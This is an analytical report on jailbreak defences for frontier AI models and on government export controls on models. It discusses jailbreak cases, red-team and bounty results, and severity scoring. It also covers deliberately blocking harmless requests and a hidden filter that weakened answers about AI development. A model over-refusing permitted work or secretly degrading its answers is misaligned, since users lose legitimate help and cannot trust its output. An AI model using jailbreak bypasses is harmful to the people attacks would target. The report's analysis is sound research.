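The fall in cost is large and convincing. The gain in security is less certain, because it is hard to estimate a rate from one flaw. At the old design's rate, testers would have found 3.7 flaws on average in 198,000 attempts, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Testers found no universal jailbreak for the last design in an estimated 1,736 hours. But experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design, with a lot of work and automated tools.

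Even a successful jailbreak can leave an attacker with a worse model. Two of the techniques that beat the old classifiers cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. The term b in the displacement formula includes everyone who gets past a control as if they had the full tool, so it overstates the harm from attacks like these.

### Fable 5 under attack

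Anthropic had used classifiers on earlier models and extended them to more subjects for Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation. They passed requests to Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions.

The fallback to Opus 4.8 leaves an attacker with a much weaker model. In a test on the Firefox browser, Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with fewer filters, produced a working exploit in 88.4% of attempts, while Opus 4.8 did so in 8.8%. In another test of exploit writing, Fable 5's filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average, so the stronger model had usually done some of the work first.

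Before the launch, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours on Fable 5 in a bounty programme without finding a universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the institute had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. At the end of June Anthropic still maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Both accounts can be true if the institute's technique did not work on enough kinds of hacking task to count as universal.

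Other tests suggest that Fable 5 was harder to break than most models but could still be broken. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 11 jailbreaks already known to the security firm 0DIN worked on Fable 5 on the first day, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. In July the research group FAR.AI measured the cost of reliably breaking four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) reports that Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300.

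Experts have so far broken every model they were given enough time to attack. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies, a researcher at the UK institute, describes how the time models resisted attack rose from ten minutes to seven hours within half a year. This is a great improvement, but seven hours is still less than one working day. CNAS reports that the institute needed six hours to break GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

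Anthropic does not expect to prevent every jailbreak, but it wants them to take so much time and effort that it notices the attempt before anyone can use the result widely. This depends on the filters and the stored records working together. Testers in a bounty programme can keep trying for weeks, but an ordinary customer whose requests set off the filters hundreds of times gives the company a reason to investigate. The bounty results may therefore understate the protection against someone with one account, and they are weak evidence about the protection against a group with a thousand.

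Outside tests also depend on the developer's cooperation. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to the institute, the first time it had skipped this step. Other outside groups did test the model, but the UK institute had come closest to a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, so the evidence is weaker without its tests.

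### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

A classifier gives each exchange a score, and the developer chooses the score at which to block. A lower threshold catches more dangerous requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses "safety margin" for requests that the company blocks even though they are probably harmless, and states that Fable 5's margin was much larger than any earlier model's.

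Blocking borderline requests as well as dangerous ones gives some protection against jailbreaks. A weak jailbreak may get a borderline request through, such as one for a routine code check, but the filter will still block a request to build an attack.

Anthropic divides requests about hacking into four groups:

| Group | Examples | Treatment when Fable 5 returned in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water supplies | Meant to block all |
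| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, breaking into a network to test its defences | Meant to block all, until Anthropic can better identify approved users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allowed in many cases, but a large share falls in the safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates, studying records of an attack | Meant to allow, with some wrong blocks |

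The second group contains the everyday work of people whom companies pay to test their defences. The owner's permission makes that work lawful, but a classifier cannot detect that permission from the text of a request.

How many lawful users a filter stops for each misuser depends mainly on how rare misuse is. Let m be the share of requests that are misuse, d the share of misuse that the filter catches and f the share of harmless requests that it blocks. Then:

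lawful requests stopped per misuse stopped = f × (1 − m) / (d × m)

If 100 of a million requests are misuse, a filter that catches 95% of misuse and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the rest stops 95 misuses and about 500 lawful requests, or roughly five lawful requests for each misuse. The next table repeats the calculation with other values, keeping d, the share of misuse caught, at 95%. The misuse rates are invented, but the blocking rates are close to those of the December 2025 trial, the practical version of 2025, and a filter that intervenes almost as often as Fable 5's could.

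| Harmless requests blocked | Misuse: 1 in 1,000 | Misuse: 1 in 10,000 | Misuse: 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5 | 5 | 53 |
| 0.38% | 4 | 40 | 400 |
| 4% | 42 | 421 | 4,210 |

A ratio as high as 421 to 1 may be acceptable if the one misuse would have been an attack on a hospital and the 421 others got a decent answer from Opus 4.8. It is much harder to defend if the misuse would have been a petty crime. A developer therefore has good reason to set a wide margin for biological weapons and a narrow one for subjects where the worst outcome is less serious.

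Wrong blocks also fall repeatedly on the same few people. If a filter wrongly blocked 0.05% of requests and these errors were spread evenly, someone who sends 200 requests a month would have about a 10% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once that month. In practice, most people will never be wrongly blocked, while a virologist may be blocked every day. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of blocked biology questions "sometimes comically" broad. Repeated blocks can therefore indicate a specialist as easily as an attacker, and a company that automatically closed accounts after a certain number of blocks would lose many of the scientists who use its models.

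Anthropic changed the balance in September with Fable 5.1, which it reports lets every customer search source code for security flaws. It also reports a wider safety margin than before but fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Both can be true because the company counts a blocked request as a false positive only if it did not mean to block it. Harmless requests blocked inside the margin are therefore not counted, though the block is just as annoying to the people who sent them. The share of all harmless requests that get blocked, for any reason, would be a better measure for comparing developers.

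### Who gets the less restricted model

If a filter cannot distinguish a security tester from an attacker, the developer can vet the customer instead. Anthropic did this with Project Glasswing, its programme for selected defenders. gentic.news lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and JPMorgan Chase among the first partners, and counts more than 40 further organisations. By early June the programme had roughly 200 partners in over 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. Partners could then move to Mythos 5, which has the hacking filters lifted.

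Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that OpenAI similarly lets only vetted security researchers and its government and business partners have unrestricted access to its models with strong hacking abilities.

Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks welcomed Fable 5's general release because he thought Glasswing was too small. "When only 200 organizations have a capability, it barely moves the needle," he told Help Net Security. Volunteers who maintain small but widely used programs lack the security departments and lawyers that can help large companies apply for access. An attacker can get into many networks through just one neglected program.

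The partners' findings can still help people outside the programme. When a partner finds a flaw in a common browser or operating system, everyone who installs the update benefits. Glasswing's confidentiality agreements limited this benefit at first, but in May Anthropic began to let partners publish their findings, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*.

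Glasswing resembles the encryption exceptions for banks in the 1990s. Both favour customers that are easy to identify and have a lot to lose, and JPMorgan Chase would have qualified for either. Both leave out small businesses and private individuals, whom nobody can vouch for. The case for Glasswing is somewhat stronger because fixing a flaw in a browser protects people who have never dealt with the company that found it, whereas a bank's encryption licence protected the bank and its customers.

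Anthropic can also enforce its exception better than the American government could enforce its own. Anyone with a copy of a 1997 export browser could try to remove the check that reserved its strong encryption for approved websites. Mythos stays on servers that Anthropic can monitor, and a partner who breaks the rules can lose access the same day. The weak point is a stolen password or a dishonest employee at one of the 200 partner organisations, because the filters that would stop an outsider are turned off for those partners.

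By September, Anthropic had opened a verification programme through which individuals as well as organisations in the life sciences could apply for looser filters on Mythos 5.1, and it planned to offer the same for cybersecurity. It had also put Mythos 5.1 inside Claude Security, a product that searches a company's code for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review. Any business on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use Claude Security. Customers can use the strong model for this one defensive task but not for anything else. This approach reaches far more defenders than individual vetting can, but it doesn't help people who cannot pay for such a plan.

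### Repairs, and how to grade a jailbreak

The developer of a hosted model can repair a filter for all users at once. By 30 June, after the bypass that led to the government's order of 12 June, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. However, the new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. It targets only the reported technique, so attackers can look for others.

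Developers need to hear about jailbreaks quickly to fix them quickly. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* says that researchers who find a serious jailbreak often have no clear way to reach the right team at a company and must rely on personal contacts. Publishing the jailbreak would help attackers. Anthropic now runs an open reporting programme for hacking jailbreaks, but its programme for chemical, biological and nuclear ones is closed to most people.

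Developers and governments also lack an agreed way to tell a trivial jailbreak from an emergency. In July Anthropic published a draft scale that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It gives a jailbreak points on four questions:

- **Capability gain:** how far does it take an attacker beyond the tools that are already available?
- **Breadth:** for how many kinds of attack does it work?
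- **Ease of weaponization:** how much effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily can somebody else find or obtain the technique?

The total points determine a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain is rated CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. Reviewers may raise the calculated level, for instance if the fault will take long to fix, but they may not lower it.

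The first question is the marginal-risk test again. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a very serious flaw in widely used software, made public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell before then would have been severe, because no other tool could find it. Today the same jailbreak would score zero, because every security scanner detects the flaw. So a jailbreak's level can fall as other tools improve, even if the developer does nothing.

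CNAS proposes a different set of four questions: how widely the jailbreak works, whether it works on long tasks as well as single answers, how dangerous the results are and how many people could reproduce it. The two lists overlap a great deal, and the more important disagreement is over who should rate the jailbreaks. CNAS wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the NSA to reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on several companies' models and rate it. A developer that rates its own jailbreaks has an obvious reason to call them minor, while a government agency might prefer to overrate them. Publishing the reasoning behind each score would make either bias easier to spot.

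Anthropic described its scale as an early draft and asked for criticism. By September it was using the scale's terms in its own reports, and it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

### What users give up

The filters on Fable 5 came with a new rule for business customers. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, even when a customer uses them through another company's cloud. It has promised not to train models on these records, to log every time an employee reads them, and to delete them then in almost all cases.

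Some customers found the rule hard to accept. Microsoft soon limited its employees' use of Fable 5 because of it, according to a report in The Verge cited by Information Age. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warns businesses that safety monitoring is now closely linked to possible government access. A government can demand only the records a company has kept, so customers are safest from such demands if the company keeps none. But without records, Anthropic could not detect an attack spread over many conversations, and it would have less evidence for deciding whether to close an account.

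Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic introduced safeguards for business customers in September. The company says these protect customers' privacy as much as keeping no data would, while still letting it act against misuse. If outside experts can confirm this, most of the conflict between privacy and monitoring would disappear for those customers.

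Users also have to accept that a few companies write the rules and can change them quickly. When Fable 5 came out, a hidden filter worsened its answers to anyone who asked for help building the most advanced AI models. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes the angry reaction. The policy analyst Dean Ball called the hidden weakening "shockingly hostile". By 11 June, two days after the launch, Anthropic had replaced the filter with the visible fallback to Opus that it used for hacking and biology.

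An open fallback lets attackers see which attempts failed, which helps them improve the next one. Hidden weakening would deny them this information, but it would also leave honest customers unable to tell whether a bad answer was a mistake or deliberate. That uncertainty is too serious a drawback in software that people rely on at work.

The Batch still objects to the open version, comparing Anthropic to a hypothetical Microsoft that forbids people to write competing programs on Windows. Anthropic's stated reason is that it does not want to speed up other developers who may build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. That is a serious concern, but the same filter also serves Anthropic's commercial interest. The filters on hacking and biology annoy paying customers, so it is easier to believe that Anthropic has them for safety. The filter on AI development keeps competitors from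 using Anthropic's best model, and customers have only the company's word for why it exists.

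## Government licences for AI models, and free-speech limits on them

The developer of a hosted model can switch it off for every customer within hours, so a government that can give the developer orders can have it switched off just as quickly. The United States did this in June 2026 under export law, which it had earlier used to restrict encryption. The order lasted eighteen days, and no court ruled on whether it was lawful. Requiring a licence to publish weights would also raise the question of whether a file of weights is speech. Courts came close to settling that question for source code in the 1990s.

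### The 2025 rule on weights

The first American attempt to license AI models covered only their weights. In January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration issued a rule on the export of AI chips and models. The rule controlled the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*. It would take about two months to do that many operations with 20,000 chips that each perform a million billion a second.

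The Biden administration's AI export controls were meant to preserve the lead of American models over China's, which a senior official put at 6 to 18 months (Axios, *Biden administration unveils global AI export controls aimed at China*, 2025). The controls even applied to weights that foreign companies had trained on chips of American origin (Caixin Global, *Detailed Explanation of New US Export Controls on AI Chips*, 2025).

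Open-weight models were exempt because officials expected them to do more economic and social good than harm. A developer needed a licence to send closed weights to one data centre in China, but could publish the same weights worldwide without one. The rule could only reinforce a developer's own decision to keep its weights secret.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it was abandoning the rule because it "stifled American innovation". Some lawyers describe the rule as rescinded and others as merely unenforced, but the part on weights never had any practical effect.

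### Eighteen days in June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to volunteer new models for government examination before release. On 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer filters, for its Glasswing partners.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its filters. The model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of the researchers' report. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites Politico's account that the administration asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted.

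On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a single company that it now needs a licence. The order took effect immediately and required a licence before any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, could use either model. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not mention. Netscape had faced a milder version of this problem in the 1990s, when it gave most Americans a browser with weak encryption because it could not keep foreigners from downloading the strong version.

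The government feared that hostile users would jailbreak the models and use them for attacks. Anthropic tested how much the Amazon technique would have helped such users. It reports that many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. All eight models it tried, even the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration exploit. In the displacement formula, r was therefore close to 1 for this technique, and blocking it could prevent almost no misuse. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but others can repeat the test because most of the models are on sale.

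The government's case looks better if it was worried about what the technique might lead to. Mythos 5 could exploit Firefox ten times as often as Opus 4.8, so a bypass that unlocked its full ability would have given attackers something they could not get elsewhere. On 12 June, nobody could be certain that the Amazon technique would stop at borderline tasks. That uncertainty was a good reason for a short pause for testing, but not for cutting off a Canadian accountant, and the comparison with weaker models should have taken days at most.

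On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. According to Bove, the list covered more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On the same day, OpenAI released its next models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request and with no licence involved.

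The government withdrew the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the new classifier, which blocks almost every use of the Amazon technique. According to Anthropic, testers from CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI centre, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were that strong, they hardly justified emergency action.

Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, tell officials about significant jailbreaks, and provide computing power for government research. The executive order had left such cooperation voluntary. Like the old encryption licence, the June order let officials see what a company was developing and gave them some influence over it. It did so in under three weeks, and this may be its most lasting effect.

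Competitors noticed the gap in the market. On 13 June Zhipu AI released GLM-5.2 and advertised that anyone could download it and run it in any country. A day later the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that none of this was a coincidence. They are probably right about the advertising, but models take a long time to train, so GLM-5.2 at least would have been released anyway.

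### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The letter gave two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

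The second ground fits the order badly, because the regulation names particular countries and the order covered every foreigner in the world. Mythos 5 would plainly interest a foreign intelligence service, but the department did not explain in the letter which military-intelligence uses it had in mind. The first ground is broader, but it is still a power to control exports, so the government also has to show that Anthropic was exporting something.

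When a customer in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, they receive an answer, but the weights and anything else a lawyer in 2025 would have called the model stay on Anthropic's servers. American law can treat something as an export even if it never crosses a border. If a company in Texas shows controlled technology or source code to a Brazilian engineer in its own office, this counts as a "deemed export" to Brazil. But a deemed export requires a "release" of the technology, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that merely using Fable 5 releases nothing, because the user never sees its weights, design or source code.

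The department's own record supports this reading. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, it advised companies that using software on a remote server is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In 2016 it added that being able to access technology does not by itself count as receiving it. Congress has also been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. The bill would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

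The government's best reply is that access gives away part of the technology if a foreign company can ask a model enough questions to train a good imitation, a process called distillation. Anthropic would find this argument hard to dismiss because it has accused DeepSeek and others of distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse-engineering ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer translates it into object code, which is practically unreadable. A skilled engineer can work backwards from object code to something like the source, but the regulations still do not treat showing object code to a foreigner as a deemed export. Slowly extracting a model's abilities through questions looks similar. Distillation also copies abilities without revealing the weights, so "release" is an odd word for it.

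Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested another theory, that some individual answers might themselves be controlled technology, such as instructions for making a part that needs an export licence. A company certainly releases its answers to the customer. This theory could support a ban on particular answers, which is roughly what the filters on Fable 5 already do. But the June letter named the models and did not mention any kind of answer.

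Anthropic had a possible defence of its own, because the export regulations do not apply to published software. According to the essay, this exception might cover a model as widely available as Fable 5. That seems doubtful, since Anthropic had let the public use the model but kept the model itself secret. The exception would fit an open-weight model much better.

The order's legal basis was strongest for Anthropic's foreign engineers, because some of them work directly with the weights, and giving a foreign national a file of weights is probably a release of technology, if the weights are controlled at all. That basis was weakest for ordinary customers, who made up nearly everyone the order affected.

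Sanctions law would not have been an easy substitute. American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the main sanctions statute forbids the president to restrict "informational materials" such as books and films, and a model's answers may well count as such materials.

If the government's reading is right, it applies to far more than two models. Any company that lets foreigners use a security tool over the internet, or whose foreign staff maintain one, might need a licence. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could instead publish a control with technical thresholds, so that developers would know in advance which models it covers. The encryption controls of the 1990s were at least predictable, since a company with a 40-bit product knew how the rules applied to it.

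### The lawsuit that ended too early

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued the government in Washington and asked a judge to cancel the order. It claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm (The Next Web, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). Legion argued that the department had exceeded its powers and that the law on informational materials protected the model.

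The government restored access a week later, and Legion dropped the suit. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports a complaint from one of Legion's lawyers that a federal agency could still shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". She was arguing for her client, but she describes the legal position correctly. The department has never conceded that it lacked the power, and no judge has considered the question. A company hit by another such order would have to bring a new suit, and would probably lose its customers before it got a ruling.

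### The book and the disk

Three Americans sued over the US export rules on encryption in the 1990s, and each time the government changed the rules before the courts had finished with the case.

Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department in 1994 whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code of several ciphers. The department replied that the book needed no licence. Karn then asked about a disk containing the same source code, and the department classed the disk as a munition. It explained that each program on the disk had its own file, ready to compile and run, while a reader of the book would have to type the code in first.

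Karn sued, and Judge Charles Richey dismissed the case in March 1996. Richey assumed that the code on the disk was speech, but concluded that the government was restricting it for what it could do on a computer, regardless of the ideas it expressed. He found that the need to intercept foreign communications justified the restriction.

The distinction between book and disk had a practical effect, absurd as it sounds, because the work of typing in hundreds of pages of code without a mistake would have put off many people. Determined people could still do it legally. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed source code of a new version of PGP and had a working program without anyone breaking American law. Nobody will do this with a large AI model. The weights of Kimi K3 would fill almost 1.9 billion pages, printed at two characters per weight and 3,000 characters per page.

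Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, had more success. He wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed a licence. In May 1999 a federal appeals court in California ruled for him two to one. It held that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, as mathematicians use equations. The licence was therefore a prior restraint, a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking. American courts allow prior restraints only under strict conditions, which the encryption rules did not meet. The rules set no clear standards for officials, let a case wait indefinitely once it reached the president, and gave applicants no real chance to go to court. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a way of operating a machine.

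In September 1999 the court withdrew that ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and in January 2000 the government relaxed the rules. Bernstein challenged the new rules too, but a judge dismissed the case in 2003 after the government said it would not enforce several of them.

Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law in Ohio and wanted to post encryption programs on his website. He lost at first, but in April 2000 a federal appeals court in Cincinnati held that source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court added that the government may still restrict code for what it does, if the government can show that the harm is real and that the restriction will reduce it. It sent the case back to be argued again under the relaxed export rules, and the case never reached a final decision.

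Two appeals court rulings, Bernstein's and Junger's, protected source code as speech. Only Junger's still stands, and it binds courts in four states. Neither ruling decided anything about object code. The Supreme Court has never decided whether source code is speech or when the government may require a licence to publish it. In 2001 another appeals court, in New York, agreed that code is speech but upheld an order that forbade a magazine to post a program for unlocking the copy protection on DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did.

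### Whether weights are speech

People who want constitutional protection for weights can start from Junger's case. Source code kept its protection even though, like a file of weights, it does something useful on a computer. Researchers publish weights, as they publish papers, so that colleagues can study, test and improve them. Much of what outsiders know about how language models work internally comes from open-weight models. A developer also chooses what its model should explain, refuse or emphasise, and these choices resemble an editor's.

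The opposing argument is that the courts protected source code because people write it and read it, whereas an algorithm sets a model's weights and the developer cannot say what most of them mean. In this respect weights are much closer to object code, which the court in Bernstein's case deliberately did not rule on.

Whether people can read a model's weights does not settle whether the weights are speech, because nobody can read a music file either, and music is speech. But unlike a music file, which contains a particular song that somebody chose to record, a file of weights contains no particular text, and its output depends mostly on what the user asks. Judges have started to notice this difference. In 2024 the Supreme Court treated a social network's selection of posts as a form of expression, but Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether this would still hold if the company left the selection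 to an AI. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's suicide, was not prepared to rule that a chatbot's words are speech.

The most likely outcome is partial protection, as in Junger's case. Training code and papers about a model would count fully as speech. Weights would get some protection, but the government could restrict them for what they do if it had good evidence. Courts would then be applying the marginal-risk test, since a judge who asked whether a restriction would reduce the harm would be asking about r. If a foreign company had already released an equally capable open-weight model, the government would have trouble showing that its restriction achieved anything. It would have a much better case for restricting weights that offered an ability not available elsewhere.

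Courts may also be more cautious with weights than with source code, because a mistake could do more harm. In 1979 a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, although every fact in it came from public sources and interviews. He reasoned that a wrong decision to allow publication could not be undone. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court reviewed his decision. Publishing weights that helped people make biological weapons could not be undone either, and people could also ask the model questions, which they can't do with an article.

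### Licences that a court can review

Jeffrey Vagle, a legal scholar, has proposed licensing with judicial safeguards. In 1965, the Supreme Court described the safeguards such a system needs when it struck down Maryland's film censorship. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time. To forbid something, the censor must go to court and prove its case, and the court must rule quickly. Until the court rules, any restriction may only preserve the status quo.

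The encryption licence failed all of these tests, which is largely why Bernstein won. The June order would have failed them too, because it took effect immediately, had no end date, and put the burden of going to court on a legal technology customer that had done nothing wrong.

A licence of the kind the Supreme Court described would suit model weights better than it suited films. A month's delay removes most of the value of a newspaper story, but it is short compared with the time it takes to train and test a large model. Delay also keeps open the option of withholding the weights, which is lost once they are published. Only a few developers could afford to train a model above a high threshold, so the court would hear few cases. It could examine secret evidence in private, as American courts already do with intelligence wiretaps.

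The serious difficulty is that judges lack the technical knowledge to assess a model themselves. They usually defer to the government on national security, and a judge with two weeks to decide whether a model is dangerous will depend on experts from the agency that wants to block it. Independent testers could help if they had access to the model. Even then, the system would cover only publishers under the jurisdiction of American courts, and the best open-weight models currently come from China.

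### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies that companies may not export freely. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) gives the official reason, that people could misuse AI to write malicious code and attack important systems. Rivalry is surely a reason too. In July, Reuters reported that officials were discussing limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

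*DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (Stan, 2026) summarises an explanation of China's draft export controls by an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. The controls would cover a large model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, it has more than two trillion weights, or it ranks among the ten most capable in the world. Models trained on what China classes as "core data" could not leave the country, and those trained on "important data" would face restrictions whatever their size. The draft would also ban the export of agents built mainly for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure.

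Unlike the June order, China's policy does not count using a Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface as an export, so foreign customers can keep using the models this way.

| | American rule of January 2025 | American order of June 2026 | Chinese draft of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending closed weights abroad | Licence from 10^26 operations | Licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Licence above the thresholds |
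| Foreigners using a hosted model | Not covered | Licence | Not covered |
| Publishing weights | Exempt | Not addressed | Automatic licence |
| Outcome | Abandoned in May 2025 | Withdrawn after 18 days | Consultation closed on 15 November |

Open-source releases would get an automatic licence, which the account described as "immediate reporting and export". Models that are already public would need nothing. The United States made a similar arrangement for free encryption programs in 2000. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, is over the Chinese threshold, but under the draft Moonshot could still publish such a model if it reported the release. The draft would therefore hardly slow the spread of Chinese open-weight models, but it would give Beijing a register of them and a procedure it could later use to hold one back.

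Companies have had to register certain transfers since the day of the announcement, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The CCTV-linked account said DeepSeek and MiniMax were the first two companies to complete the process and receive permission for open-source and overseas licensing. The rest was still a proposal when the consultation closed, and English-language news outlets had reported no final version by early December.

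## Where people go when a control stops them

Someone blocked by a licence requirement, a filter or withheld model weights can still try something else. Critics of such controls often assume that nearly everyone does. Police heard the same objection when they guarded a target, and criminologists have tested it many times.

### What happens to blocked crime

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make a particular crime harder to commit. They looked for displacement and for its opposite, diffusion of benefits, in which crime also falls where the measure does not apply. They concluded that displacement was the exception and, when it occurred, was smaller on average than the gain from the measure.

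The evaluations contained 572 separate checks. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks them down by what the offenders might have changed:

| What offenders might change | Checks | Found displacement | Found diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Kind of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
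| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

These figures count how often researchers found any displacement, not how much of the crime moved, so 26% can't be used as s in the displacement formula. Researchers found displacement and diffusion about equally often overall, but that result depends on the checks on place. A thief who hears that police are watching one street may avoid the next street too, but somebody who switches AI models is changing method. Without the checks on place, researchers found displacement in 28% of cases and diffusion in only 17%. Even so, they found no switch in more than three quarters of the checks on method.

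Offenders often don't switch to another target or crime, because the alternative is unfamiliar, riskier or not worth the effort. A casual shoplifter who can no longer steal from the local supermarket is unlikely to travel to a distant one. After Sweden introduced new identity checks, cheque fraud fell sharply, and researchers found no rise in various other crimes the fraudsters might have taken up. Career criminals and addicts are more likely to keep offending. The Center also warns that researchers miss some displacement, for instance when offenders move to another jurisdiction or to internet fraud.

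Software removes much of the effort that deters the shoplifter. A user who is refused by one model can download another, or open an account with one, and type the same request. eucrim, a publication on European criminal law, reports that online criminal markets recover quickly because new platforms appear and forums direct buyers and sellers to them. But those buyers and sellers are already committed to crime. Somebody who asks a chatbot on impulse how to get into a former partner's email is more like the shoplifter, and may well stop at the first refusal.

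### The criminals who bought special phones

The use of encrypted phones is an unusually well-documented case of committed offenders changing tools. Drug traffickers knew that police could tap ordinary phones, so they bought encrypted ones. EncroChat charged about €1,000 for a phone and €1,500 for each six months of service. It advertised perfect anonymity, and its helpdesk could erase a phone remotely.

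French police began investigating EncroChat in 2017 because they kept finding its phones in operations against organised crime. They traced the service to servers in France and eventually got past the encryption. *A Real-World Law-Enforcement Hack* (Albrecht, Park and colleagues, 2026), the technical account of the case, describes EncroChat as both the maker of the phones and the operator of the service. Its messaging was based on the protocol of the respected free app Signal, but customers had to trust one small company for everything else. By June 2023 the operation had led to 6,558 arrests, according to Eurojust's *Dismantling encrypted criminal EncroChat communications leads to over 6 500 arrests* (2023).

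After EncroChat shut down in 2020, many of its users moved to a rival, Sky ECC, which police were already investigating. Eurojust's *New major interventions to block encrypted communications of criminal networks* (2021) reports that by mid-February 2021 police could follow the messages of about 70,000 Sky ECC users.

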